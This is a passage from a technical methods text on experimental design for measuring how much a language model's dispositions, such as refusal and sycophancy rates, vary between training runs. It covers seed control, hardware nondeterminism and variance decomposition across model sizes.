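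The scoring rules need as much care as the judge. Domingues and colleagues discard incoherent responses and count a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100. For behaviors such as giving dangerous advice, they keep refusals in the total, since refusing is the right response. For behaviors such as sycophancy, where a refusal can't be graded, they leave refusals out. Leaving refusals out increases evaluation noise, because a model that refuses half of the prompts has half as many responses to grade. If the runs refuse different prompts, their sycophancy rates also cover different situations. One solution is to compute the rate only on prompts that every run at every size answers, although this excludes the prompts on which the runs disagree about whether to answer.

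## Controlling initialization, data order, data sample and hardware

After evaluation noise is removed, V still combines the effects of initialization, data order, data sample and hardware. These effects need not shrink together as models grow, so an experimenter who wants to know why a disposition does or doesn't self-average has to vary one source while holding the others fixed. The experimenter also has to check that the others stayed fixed, because some published runs varied something other than what their labels indicated.

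### Separate random number generators

Training code often takes one global seed. If that seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, the experimenter sees initialization 1 with order 1 and initialization 2 with order 2, but never initialization 1 with order 2. Any difference between the runs could then come from the weights, the order or the pairing of the two, and no later analysis can separate these sources. DataDecide, the public collection of pretrained models that Chang and colleagues used, has this limitation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) had it too in its original runs, and found signs of an interaction only after ninety more pretraining runs that recombined the initializations and orders of ten seeds.

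A global seed causes another problem when model size changes. If one generator supplies all the random numbers, a larger model uses more of them for its initial weights before the data is shuffled, so the same seed gives small and large models different data orders. With a separate generator and seed for each source of randomness, drawing more numbers for one doesn't change the others.

Separate settings are not enough if the software links them. In the training code behind DataDecide, the data-order seed defaults to the initialization seed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout (switching off randomly chosen units during training) but not the shuffle, so all three runs in each group trained on the same batches in the same order. The paper calls the resulting standard deviations a lower bound on the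 full variation, but the variance under one particular order can exceed the total variance, even though the average over many orders cannot.

### Initialization

To vary initialization alone, the experimenter changes the seed used to generate the initial weights and feeds every run the same stored batches. The safest way to hold initialization fixed is to save the initial weights to a file and load them in every run, since a new software version may produce different weights from the same seed.

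Researchers can check that two runs have the same initialization by comparing their weights before the first training step. Chang and colleagues did this for each tensor (block of weights) when they repeated a released run, and all 99 matched exactly. Some tensors matched even with the wrong seeds, because normalization weights start at 1 whatever the seed, so the comparison has to cover every tensor.

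The PolyPythias, a public suite of small language models, include models meant to vary only the initialization or only the data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked early checkpoints and found that the models labeled as having new weight seeds shared both initialization and data order with the original. These models still ended up as far from the original as models with a new data order, so comparing only the finished models would not have revealed the mistake. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used variants of this kind to study how much different types of text contribute to learning, and suggested that data order may matter somewhat more than initialization. If its runs were mislabeled in the same way, its initialization comparison measured only hardware noise.

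The scale of the initial weights is part of the recipe, unlike their random draw. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale in image classifiers. Average test accuracy varied across scales by 26.5 percentage points with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, and by 4.3 points with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. The difference disappeared with a well-tuned version of gradient descent. A scale that changes with model size could therefore shift a disposition's mean, so the experimenter should choose the scaling rule in advance.

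### Data order

Data order also determines which examples share a batch. An experimenter can hold the order fixed by saving the batches to disk and replaying them, or by storing the examples' ID numbers in order. They can vary only the order by reshuffling the same examples and reloading the same initial weights.

The way documents are cut into sequences and the batch size can both change the data order unnoticed. Language-model training usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. Shuffling the documents before the cut changes which texts share a sequence, so cutting first and shuffling the finished sequences better isolates the effect of order. If larger models train with bigger batches, the same list of examples produces different batches at each model size.

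Logging the example numbers in every batch of each run allows a direct check of data order. A checksum, a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does, makes long logs easy to compare. Released models often come without such logs, but their data order can be tested indirectly because a language model predicts text slightly better if it has just trained on it. Chang and colleagues reconstructed the data order of released 150-million-parameter models and measured their loss (prediction error) on the 50 batches before step 1,250. Each model's loss was about 0.30 nats lower under the order reconstructed for its seed than under any other order.

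The loss curve is a poor substitute for these checks. Chang and colleagues expected a 150-million-parameter rerun to stay within 1% of the released run's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, but the gap reached 4.7% on one test set. They then started a second run with the same seed, code and settings, which differed from their first by a similar amount or more, so the gap was not evidence of a wrong seed.

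### Data sample

When a model trains on only part of a large corpus, changing the "data order" seed also changes the data sample. Suppose the corpus has 1 trillion tokens and each run reads the first 100 billion after a shuffle. Two runs with different shuffles share only about 10% of their text. If every run reads the whole dataset, a new shuffle changes only the order.

Experimenters can vary data sample and data order separately by drawing equal-sized subsets from one pool, saving the list of examples in each, and then shuffling each list with a separate seed. They can confirm the result by comparing checksums between runs. The checksums of the sorted lists match if two runs used the same sample, and those of the unsorted lists also match if the runs used the same order.

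Jahn and Siebert (2022), in *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter*, used a design of this type for a network that counts bus and train passengers. They shuffled 8,000 videos and split them into four groups of 2,000. They trained on each group with ten weight seeds and four training seeds, which separates the effect of the data sample from other sources of variation. The training seed set both data order and dropout, so the design doesn't separate the effects of those two.

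They also trained on larger sets, each made of three of the four groups. Any two of these sets share two-thirds of their videos, which hides much of the variation between samples. If each example's influence adds up, the variance between the sets is a third of what fresh samples of that size would give. Disjoint subsets avoid this. If the pool is too small for them, any two subsets should at least share the same fraction of their examples at every dataset size, because growing overlap would make the sample variance appear to shrink.

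Two samples with no examples in common cannot have the same order. Applying the same shuffle to both still puts different text at each position. To compare samples fairly, the experimenter needs to test several orders of each, so that the effect of a favorable order is not mistaken for an effect of the sample.

Drawing a new data sample is also different from changing the data recipe. Samples from one recipe share a source, filters and an intended mixture. Changing the filters or the share of computer code changes the recipe, and so does replacing one safety dataset with another, as Chang and colleagues did in one of their tests. The unit of sampling also matters because, if a corpus is stored by website or date, subsets made of whole files can differ much more than random sets of documents.

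### Hardware nondeterminism

The order in which parallel chips add numbers can vary, and this can affect the result because computers round after each addition. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The rounding errors in training are usually far smaller, but they occur in an enormous number of sums. On a graphics processor (GPU), many parallel units add their results to a shared total, often through atomic additions. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes these additions as happening in the order the threads arrive.

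No seed controls this source. The experimenter can either let it vary, by repeating a run with all seeds fixed, or remove it with deterministic software, which makes the parallel units wait and add their results in a set order. To check that the variation is gone, the experimenter can run the same training twice and compare checksums of the final weights. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, obtained identical checksums for a network of 1.83 million parameters that classifies heart rhythms, after fixing the initial weights, the batch order and all GPU operations. The guarantee covers only runs on the same hardware.

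A loss log is too coarse for this check. Chang and colleagues started three runs of a billion-parameter model from the same seed. Almost all the weight tensors differed after one step, but the losses, logged to four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26.

Different chip models, software versions and numbers of chips also change the order of additions, but they aren't random draws. They become a problem if they vary with model size, as the number of chips usually does. An experimenter can sometimes avoid this by training the small models on as many chips as the large ones, though this is less efficient. Otherwise, training a few small models on the large-model setup can show whether that setup shifts the disposition.

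### Draws that are easy to forget

Dropout and data augmentation, which randomly alters training examples (for instance, by flipping images), each need their own seed. Some methods add other noise at every training step, as *The FID Lottery* (2026) notes for image generators. Turning off these sources of randomness would simplify the experiment but also change the training procedure.

Post-training often has several stages, each with its own data order. Chang and colleagues used one seed for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and another for training on pairs of better and worse answers. These seeds changed only the order of the examples, because dropout was off and training added no new weights. Other setups add new weights, which need their own seed.

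Reinforcement learning is harder to control because the model generates its own training data. It samples responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The sampling needs a seed, and so does the scoring if a language model does it. Even with these seeds fixed, differences in how hardware rounds numbers can change the text. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), two responses diverge permanently once a single token differs. The rounding can also depend on how many requests a server handles at once. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason models give varying answers even when they always choose the most likely token.

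The software that samples responses and the software that updates the weights may also assign different probabilities to the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) fixes the order of computation in both so that their results agree bit for bit. Repeating a reinforcement-learning run exactly requires this control over both sampling and training.

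The sampled responses cannot stay fixed when another source of randomness varies. For example, models with different initial weights will soon write different responses even with the same sampling seed. Replaying stored responses would prevent this, but the model would no longer learn from its own output, which changes the training recipe. The experimenter can fix the sampling seed and should count any remaining differences in the responses as part of the effect of initialization.

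### How training amplifies small differences

Two papers from 2021 showed that very small changes can make training runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of nondeterminism over 100 runs while keeping the others constant. They ran the GPU library in deterministic mode unless it was the source under study. Their main test used a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. In the table, disagreement is the average share of test images on which two runs give different answers.

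| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

For the last row, they moved one randomly chosen initial weight to the next number the computer can represent, a change of less than a billionth in their example. This produced almost as much variation as changing everything. The same pattern appeared in a small language model. But in linear models, which have no hidden layers, the same kind of change altered none of the test predictions. This fits the earlier argument that the starting weights don't matter if the training objective has a single minimum.

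The accuracy column is weaker evidence about dispositions than it seems. For an error rate of 10% on 10,000 test images, Jordan's formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points from the limited test set alone, and all the figures are close to that (although the proof covers only two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten). The experiment therefore shows that any source can change individual predictions, but not that all sources contribute equally to V.

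Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found a larger difference between sources of randomness than Summers and Dinneen did. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times per setting and stored the batches to fix both data order and augmentation. On CPUs, two runs disagreed on 7.96% of test images with nothing fixed, and on none with everything fixed. On GPUs, the weights diverged within 100 steps even with everything fixed, and the final models disagreed on 3.7% of images. Hardware noise alone thus produced nearly half as much disagreement as leaving everything unfixed, whereas in Summers and Dinneen's experiment it produced almost as much. The two experiments used different networks and training settings, and neither experiment shows why the results differ.

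Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined when training is most sensitive to small changes to the weights. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and continued training both with identical batches and deterministic computation. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A rise in loss along this line, called a barrier, means the networks have settled into separate solutions.

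Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier in an image classifier. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10% of the initial weight scale still produced a barrier. Summers and Dinneen had found that accuracy varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness after 50 of 500 epochs (passes through the data) as when they introduced it at the start. These results are compatible, because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one small change and then kept everything identical.

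A longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises), larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made the classifier more stable, as shown by lower barriers. Even a long warm-up and a wide network together did not eliminate the barriers at the start of training. The result for width does not show whether larger models amplify noise less, because the wide network had fewer layers than the original and a similar number of parameters.

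Pretrained networks were generally much more stable than newly initialized ones. But in some fine-tuning tasks with the language models BERT and OLMo, longer pretraining made the networks less stable. Sensitivity during pretraining is therefore a poor predictor of sensitivity during post-training, when many dispositions form.

Experiments that vary one seed at a time in language models also show that each source of randomness has a large effect. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. With five runs per setting, each figure has an uncertainty of about a third, so the three are indistinguishable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially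 when only the initialization changed.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) bears more directly on dispositions because it measured behavior on unfamiliar inputs. It combined three data-order seeds with five weight-initialization seeds. Both kinds of seed affected how the models generalized, to about the same extent, but neither affected accuracy on familiar inputs.

### What deterministic training costs

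How much determinism slows computation depends on the operation and the software. Summers and Dinneen estimated a slowdown of about 15% for the GPU library they used in 2021. In current language models, attention relates the tokens of a text to one another, and *DASH* (2026) reports that making it deterministic can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's scheduling method makes attention's deterministic backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, up to 1.28 times as fast. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a performance loss of about 20% when the order of additions in matrix multiplication is fixed.

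The overhead can be lower when developers design the whole system around determinism. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for pretraining, post-training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports an overhead of about 34% for deterministic sampling in reinforcement learning with the open-source system SGLang. SGLang's developers have also made reinforcement-learning training fully reproducible.

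For a test of self-averaging, this slowdown reduces the number of runs that fit in a fixed compute budget. If determinism lowered the speed of all training by 20%, a budget for ten ordinary runs would cover eight deterministic ones. At 37.9%, it would cover six. Fewer runs give a less certain estimate of V, so determinism is worth using only for a question that can't be answered with ordinary runs.

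### What to fix and what to leave free

If training amplifies any perturbation, fixing three of the four sources may remove little variance. In Summers and Dinneen's classifier, varying only the GPU library still produced about 70% of the variance in accuracy seen when everything varied. Varying initialization alone could also produce nearly the full variance, because either source is enough to change the run's outcome. A small change in V when initialization is fixed is therefore not evidence that initialization is unimportant. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, cite earlier work that similarly recommended either controlling nondeterminism at every level of hardware and software or not trying to control it at all.

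A sensible first step is therefore to do a few same-seed reruns at a small size, with determinism off. If they vary as much as runs with different seeds, hardware noise alone can produce the full spread, and fixing seeds will not reduce it. If they vary much less, the intended random draws add variation of their own, and it is worth separating them. Both outcomes occur in practice. In weight space, the distance between Chang and colleagues' first same-seed pretraining rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. *The FID Lottery*, by contrast, attributes the variation between its image generators to the intended draws.

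The experimenter should repeat this control for post-training, since the result may differ there. When Chang and colleagues post-trained one base model twice with the same seed, the final weights were 6.4 apart, compared with 34.3 when they changed the seed. Data order clearly affected the weights at that stage, even though the hardware remained nondeterministic.

Testing whether total V shrinks with size requires independent draws of every source of randomness the claim covers, but it doesn't require deterministic training. Determinism is necessary to measure the effect of one source with hardware noise completely removed. In a deterministic setup, flipping one random bit of the initial weights can serve as a repeatable substitute for hardware noise and show whether training amplifies a tiny disturbance. However, real hardware noise continues throughout training and could have a larger effect.

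## Arranging the runs and decomposing the variance

An experimenter who can set each source of randomness separately still has to choose which settings to combine, and three layouts are common. In a one-at-a-time layout, one source varies while the others stay fixed. In a crossed layout, the experimenter trains every chosen initialization with every chosen data order. In a nested layout, runs branch from earlier runs, for example with several post-training runs starting from each pretraining run. Each layout estimates different parts of V, which are easy to confuse.

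### Main effects and interactions

Take two sources, initialization and data order, and leave hardware noise aside for now. If the two are drawn independently, the run-to-run variance splits into three parts:

V = V_I + V_O + V_IO.

Each initialization has an average disposition, taken over runs with every possible data order. The main effect of initialization, V_I, is the variance of these averages across initializations. The main effect of data order, V_O, is the variance across data orders of the averages taken over initializations. The interaction, V_IO, is the remaining variance, which depends on the particular combination of initialization and data order. It is large if, for example, an initialization raises flattery with one data order and lowers it with another. Statisticians call this split the analysis of variance, or ANOVA.

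If an experimenter fixes the data order and varies only the initialization, the variance across runs is V_I + V_IO, not V_I alone, when averaged over the orders that could have been fixed. The V_IO term appears because the interaction with the fixed order also changes from run to run. Similarly, varying only the order gives V_O + V_IO. The two results add up to V + V_IO, which exceeds the total variance V whenever there is an interaction. For example, if V_I and V_O are both 1 and V_IO is 2, the total is 4, but each single-source experiment gives 3, for a sum of 6.

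In the same example, fixing the initialization while the other source varies removes only V_I, so the variance falls from 4 to 3. Initialization therefore seems to matter much more when it is the only source that varies than when it is the only one held fixed. Both results are correct. Jordan points out that published rankings of the sources conflict, with some experiments finding that initialization matters more than data order and others finding the reverse. Some of that conflict could come from comparing different sums of components, though the training settings differed too.

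With two sources, three conditions are enough to recover the components: one where both sources vary, one where only initialization varies, and one where only data order varies. V_I is the total variance minus the variance when only order varies, and V_O is the total minus the variance when only initialization varies. *Pre-training under infinite compute* had these three conditions. Its variance was 86% of the total when only initialization varied and 77% when only data order varied, which adds up to 163%. Subtraction gives 23% for V_I, 14% for V_O, and 63% for the interaction and hardware noise together. With only five runs per condition, these shares do little more than illustrate the arithmetic. Single-source variances also add up to more than the total in the image generators of *The FID Lottery*.

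### Jordan's single-source experiment

Jordan ran a much larger experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10, with separate seeds for initialization, data order and augmentation, and 4,000 runs per condition. After 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points when only the initialization varied and 0.160 when everything varied. The variance from initialization alone was therefore 97.5% of the total.

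Varying only the data order, or only the augmentation, also produced about the full variance, so we cannot attribute nearly all of it to initialization. With three sources, varying initialization alone measures V_I plus every interaction that involves initialization. The missing 2.5% estimates the main effects of order and augmentation plus the interaction between them. By the same reasoning, if order alone produces nearly the full variance, V_I must be close to zero. All three main effects are therefore small, and almost all the variance comes from interactions. One initialization would give about the same accuracy as another when averaged over many data orders.

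Jordan's next test supports this reading. Jordan gave two networks the same seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation, but multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 epochs they disagreed on 5.14% of test images, nearly the same as the 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

Training for only one epoch gave a different split. Each source alone produced 25–40% less variance than all three together, so the three single-source variances add up to 180–225% of the total. This implies that interactions made up at least 40% of the total, but main effects could still be substantial. Since larger models usually train for longer, the balance between main effects and interactions could shift with size even if total V did not.

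In this experiment, most of the variance in test accuracy came from the finite test set, and only about 4% came from real differences between the networks. The 64-epoch result is therefore almost no evidence of how those differences divide among the sources. A test of dispositions should apply the correction for a finite prompt set to each variance component as well as to the total.

### Why contributions need not add up

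Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, derived the variance components exactly for a simple network with two linear layers. The first layer keeps its random initial weights, and training adjusts only the second, with a penalty on large weights (regularization). The training inputs (samples), the noise in the training labels and the initialization are all random, so the variance of the network's prediction splits into three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

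Their formulas show how large interactions can be. Suppose the penalty is very weak and the second layer has as many weights as there are training examples, so that it can only just fit them. For one of their example settings, the formulas give these shares of the variance (the strengths of the penalty are 0.01 and 0.36):

| Component | Weak penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, main effect | 10% | 41% |
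| Initialization, main effect | 9% | 20% |
| Samples × initialization | 54% | 23% |
| Interactions with label noise | 28% | 16% |

Label noise has no main effect and contributes to the variance only through its interactions. With the best penalty, the total variance is about six times smaller. Lin and Dobriban say they do not fully understand why the interactions are so large under a weak penalty.

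They also show that when an analyst removes the sources one after another, the result depends on the order. Each step assigns to one source its main effect and all its interactions with the sources not yet removed. With the weak penalty, removing label noise, then samples, then initialization attributes 64% of the variance to samples and 9% to initialization. Swapping the last two steps attributes 10% to samples and 63% to initialization for the same network, because the interaction between the two is assigned to whichever is removed first.

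This theory concerns predictions on individual inputs, so it is more relevant to a response profile than to an average rate. It also leaves out data order and hardware. But it shows that large interactions can arise even in a linear network, and that a better recipe can shrink them.

### Estimating a main effect from shared seeds

Two runs that share an initialization but have independent data orders have only that initialization's average effect in common, so the covariance between their scores is V_I. Similarly, the covariance between runs that share only a data order is V_O.

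An experimenter can estimate a main effect without a full crossed table. To estimate V_I, the variance due to initialization, they could train twice from each of 20 initializations, with a fresh data order every time, and compute the covariance within the 20 pairs. If the two runs in a pair are no more alike than runs from different pairs, V_I is close to zero.

Chang and colleagues compared runs in this way, using correlations between refusal profiles. They trained two extra models, each combining the initialization of one released model with the data order of the other, so the four models covered every combination of two initializations and two data orders. After post-training, profiles correlated at 0.822 when the pretraining runs shared only an initialization, 0.822 when they shared only a data order and 0.823 when they shared neither. Neither initialization nor data order had a detectable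 main effect on the profile, although the comparison included only two of each.

### From a crossed table to components

A crossed layout estimates both main effects together. Suppose an experimenter combines three initializations with three data orders and trains each combination twice with the same seeds. The invented figures below are refusal rates in percent, each based on enough responses to make evaluation noise negligible.

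| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization 1 | 17, 19 | 16, 16 | 19, 21 | 18 |
| Initialization 2 | 18, 22 | 20, 22 | 18, 20 | 20 |
| Initialization 3 | 19, 19 | 22, 24 | 24, 24 | 22 |
| Mean | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

The calculation begins with four mean squares, each of which measures one kind of spread:

- **Initialization:** the row means have a variance of 4. Each rests on six runs, so the mean square is 6 × 4 = 24.
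- **Data order:** the column means have a variance of 1, which gives 6 × 1 = 6.
- **Interaction:** adding the row and column effects to the overall mean predicts each cell's average. For the top left cell the prediction is 18 + 19 − 20 = 17, but the actual average is 18, which leaves 1. The squares of all nine leftovers sum to 18. Multiplying by the two runs per cell and dividing by (3 − 1)(3 − 1) gives 9.
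- **Within cells:** the variance of the two runs in a cell, averaged over the nine cells, is 2.

Each mean square contains more than one component. With V_E for the variance within a cell, their expected values are

initialization: V_E + 2V_IO + 6V_I
data order: V_E + 2V_IO + 6V_O
interaction: V_E + 2V_IO
within cells: V_E.

Solving from the bottom up gives V_E = 2, V_IO = (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5, V_I = (24 − 9)/6 = 2.5 and V_O = (6 − 9)/6 = −0.5. The four components sum to 7.5 squared points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 points.

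The covariance method gives the same V_I. For each pair of cells, it multiplies the deviations of the two cell averages from the overall mean. The average product is 1.33 over all pairs in the same row and −1.17 over all pairs that share neither row nor column. The second average is negative because deviations from a sample mean sum to zero. V_I is the difference between the two averages, 2.5.

Three initializations are far too few to estimate V_I reliably. Its standard error in this table is about 4, which is larger than the estimate itself. Adding data orders would not help much, because the precision of V_I depends mainly on the number of initializations.

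In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used a much larger table. They fine-tuned BERT on each of three tasks with every combination of 25 initializations and 25 data orders, and on a fourth task with 15 of each. Only the 2,048 weights in the new output layer, out of 340 million in total, were initialized randomly. On a paraphrase task, the standard deviation of the score was 0.061 overall, and averaged 0.058 with the initialization fixed and 0.059 with the order fixed. Squaring these values suggests that V_I accounts for about 10% of the variance, V_O for 6%, and interaction and hardware noise together for 84%. These shares are rough because Dodge and colleagues averaged standard deviations instead of variances and rounded the results.

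They found evidence that some seeds are better than others, but their significance test overstates it because they chose the best and worst seeds to compare after seeing the scores. Even if all 25 seeds were equally good, the best and worst averages would typically differ by about 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value near 0.005. Only three of their eight p-values are far below that. Testing all 25 averages together would avoid the problem. The rankings of one initialization are more convincing evidence. It came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which would be unlikely if V_I were zero.

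### Hardware noise and the residual

An experimenter can pair initialization 1 with every data order, but can't reproduce one run's rounding errors in another, because no seed controls hardware noise. Hardware noise therefore has no row or column in the table. It appears only as the difference between runs in the same cell, and V_E includes all of its interactions with the seeds.

With one run per cell, we cannot separate V_E from V_IO. In the table above, they would appear as a single residual of about 5.5. Same-seed reruns separate them, and only some cells need reruns if hardware noise is similar across all cells. Alternatively, deterministic training makes V_E zero, so the whole residual is the interaction, V_IO.

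Chang and colleagues reran pretraining with the same seed, which separates the seed's effect from other variation between runs. On their main data recipe, profiles correlated at 0.985 when two models came from the same pretraining run, at 0.844 when they came from separate runs with the same seed, and at 0.814 when the seeds differed. Sharing both initialization and data order thus accounts for 0.030 of the 0.171 gap between the highest and lowest correlations. The other 0.141 appeared between runs with the same seed, but without the reruns it too would have looked like an effect of the seed.

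The meaning of a residual depends on what the experimenter repeated. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) crossed 30 training seeds with a set of test maps for game-playing agents and evaluated every agent three times on every map. Training was exactly reproducible, so the residual was evaluation noise. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), each cell is a combination of on/off training choices, repeated with different seeds, so the residual is the whole run-to-run variance.

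The latter experiment also shows the risk of guessing the residual. With a single seed, the only way to estimate the noise in a measured effect was to assume that most effects were zero, which gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats. Repeated runs later gave a standard error of about 0.0013 nats for effects averaged over two seeds, or about 0.0018 nats for one seed.

### Nested layouts

A nested design suits training in stages because many post-training runs can start from one pretrained model. Let V_B be the variance between pretrained (base) models and V_P the variance between post-training runs of the same base model. The spread among runs within each base model gives a direct estimate of V_P. With n post-training runs per base model, the base models' averages have variance V_B + V_P/n, so subtracting V_P/n gives an estimate of V_B.

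Chang and colleagues used this layout to study average non-refusal rates. They trained three base models on each of 25 data recipes and post-trained each base model twice. The standard deviation was 2.7 points between base models and 2.1 between post-training runs, so V_B was about 7.3 and V_P about 4.4. Pretraining therefore accounted for about 60% of the run-to-run variance within a recipe. This estimate is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the base models' share of total variance, including variance between recipes, was 16% to 59%.

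Each of a recipe's six models shares a base model with another, so the six are not independent runs. Their ordinary sample variance would average 10.2, below the true V of 11.7.

A nested layout cannot divide V_B into initialization, data order and hardware noise. It also assigns any interaction between the two stages to post-training, as in Lin and Dobriban's ordered splits. If one post-training order makes one base model refuse more and another refuse less, the difference counts toward V_P. Reusing the same post-training orders under every base model makes the layout crossed, so the main effect of post-training order can be estimated separately. Chang and colleagues reused their seeds, so their models would allow this analysis.

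Some sources can only be nested, such as data orders under data samples that have no examples in common.

### Fixed factors, negative estimates and fitting

Seed is a random factor because the experimenter wants to generalize to untried seeds and has no interest in any particular one. A fixed factor has levels that are of interest in themselves, such as two safety datasets or five model sizes. Its effect is a set of differences between those levels, and calling it a variance is misleading because the value depends on which levels the experimenter picked.

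Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, crossed a fixed factor, audio compression, with a random one, the seed. They adapted a speech recognizer at three compression levels, using the same three seeds at each, and measured how unequal its error rates were across ethnic groups. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation, compression for 8.3% and the residual for 6.4%. A seed that gave unequal results at one compression level tended to do so at the others. This main effect is large, unlike anything in Jordan's 64-epoch runs, possibly because every run started from the same trained weights, which may have kept small differences from growing. For gaps between age groups, however, compression accounted for 90.8%. These percentages are shares of a sum of squares over only nine runs, and the seed would account for 25% on average even in pure noise.

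Crossing seeds with model size makes sense for data order, because models of different sizes can train on the same sequence of batches. It means little for initialization, because the weights that a seed generates in a small model do not correspond to those it generates in a large one.

The negative V_O in the worked table has no physical meaning. The estimate is a difference between two noisy mean squares, so it can fall below zero, and a negative value suggests that V_O is small. Reveron-Fonseca reports such estimates as zero. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), which separates variation between research ideas, their implementations and training seeds, bounds its published standard deviations at zero but keeps the raw negative estimates in its data files. Keeping the negative estimates is better for a test of self-averaging, as it is for estimates of total V.

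The mean-square formulas require the same number of runs in every cell. If some runs crash, restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is more practical. It finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, while accounting for the mean also being estimated. If the table is complete and the formulas give no negative estimates, REML gives the same answer. REML software usually keeps every component at or above zero, and in the worked table it would give 2.7 for V_I, 0 for V_O, 3 for V_IO and 2 for V_E. REML assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution, which is not true if runs fall into separate clusters.

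### Which layout to use

If the aim is only to learn whether total V shrinks with size, every run should use fresh seeds for everything, because shared seeds make runs more alike and lower their sample variance. In a three-by-three table of initializations and orders with one run per cell, a quarter of all pairs share an initialization and another quarter share an order, so the sample variance is on average (V_I + V_O)/4 below V.

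Ranking the sources requires a crossed table with some same-seed reruns, or pairs of runs that share one source. Comparing the spreads from varying one source at a time is less informative, because both spreads include the interaction term V_IO. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports similar effects for data order and initialization, which could come from equal main effects or from a large interaction. If the interaction dominates, a ranking has little practical use, because fixing any single source would barely reduce V.

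A nested layout is the best way to find out whether a disposition varies because of pretraining or post-training. It needs at least two post-training runs under each of several base models. The experimenter should repeat it at every model size, because V_B and V_P may shrink at different rates. If V_B fell with size while V_P stayed constant, total R would fall at first and then level off, and only the nested layout would show that post-training was the reason.

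## Choosing the model and dataset sizes

The sizes worth training depend on which trends the experimenter needs to tell apart. As model size N grows, R could fall about as fast as 1/N, fall more slowly, fall to a floor above zero, or stay constant. In the table, R starts at 0.04 in every case (a typical deviation of 20% from the mean), and N is expressed in multiples of the smallest model's size.

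| Hypothesis | Example | R at 10× | R at 100× | R at 1,000× | Typical deviation at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay near 1/N | 0.04/N | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 | 0.6% |
| Slower decay | 0.04/√N | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.0013 | 3.6% |
| Decay to a floor | 0.03/N + 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 10% |
| No decay | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 20% |

If the mean flattery rate were 20% at every size, runs of the largest model would typically differ from that mean by about 0.1, 0.7, 2 or 4 percentage points, depending on the case. The disposition self-averages only in the first two cases. The fourth is a real possibility, because variation between runs of the image generators in *The FID Lottery* did not decrease steadily across four widths.

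The second and third hypotheses give almost the same R at 10× but differ eightfold at 1,000×, so an experiment with two sizes a factor of ten apart could not distinguish them. A curve with a floor has three unknowns (its initial height, its exponent and the floor), so it can fit any three plausible points exactly. Testing it therefore takes at least four sizes, which should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and cover a factor of 100 or more. It also helps to fit the curve to the results from the smaller sizes and write down a prediction for the largest before training at that size.

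### Where 1/N comes from

Theory supports the fastest of these curves. In some networks with one hidden layer, the output is the average of w terms, one per neuron, where w is the width of the layer. If the terms vary independently between initializations, the variance of the output is proportional to 1/w. Training complicates this because all the neurons respond to the same errors. Mean-field theory replaces the individual influences of the other neurons on each neuron with their average influence. In an infinitely wide network, each neuron then behaves like an independent draw from a single distribution.

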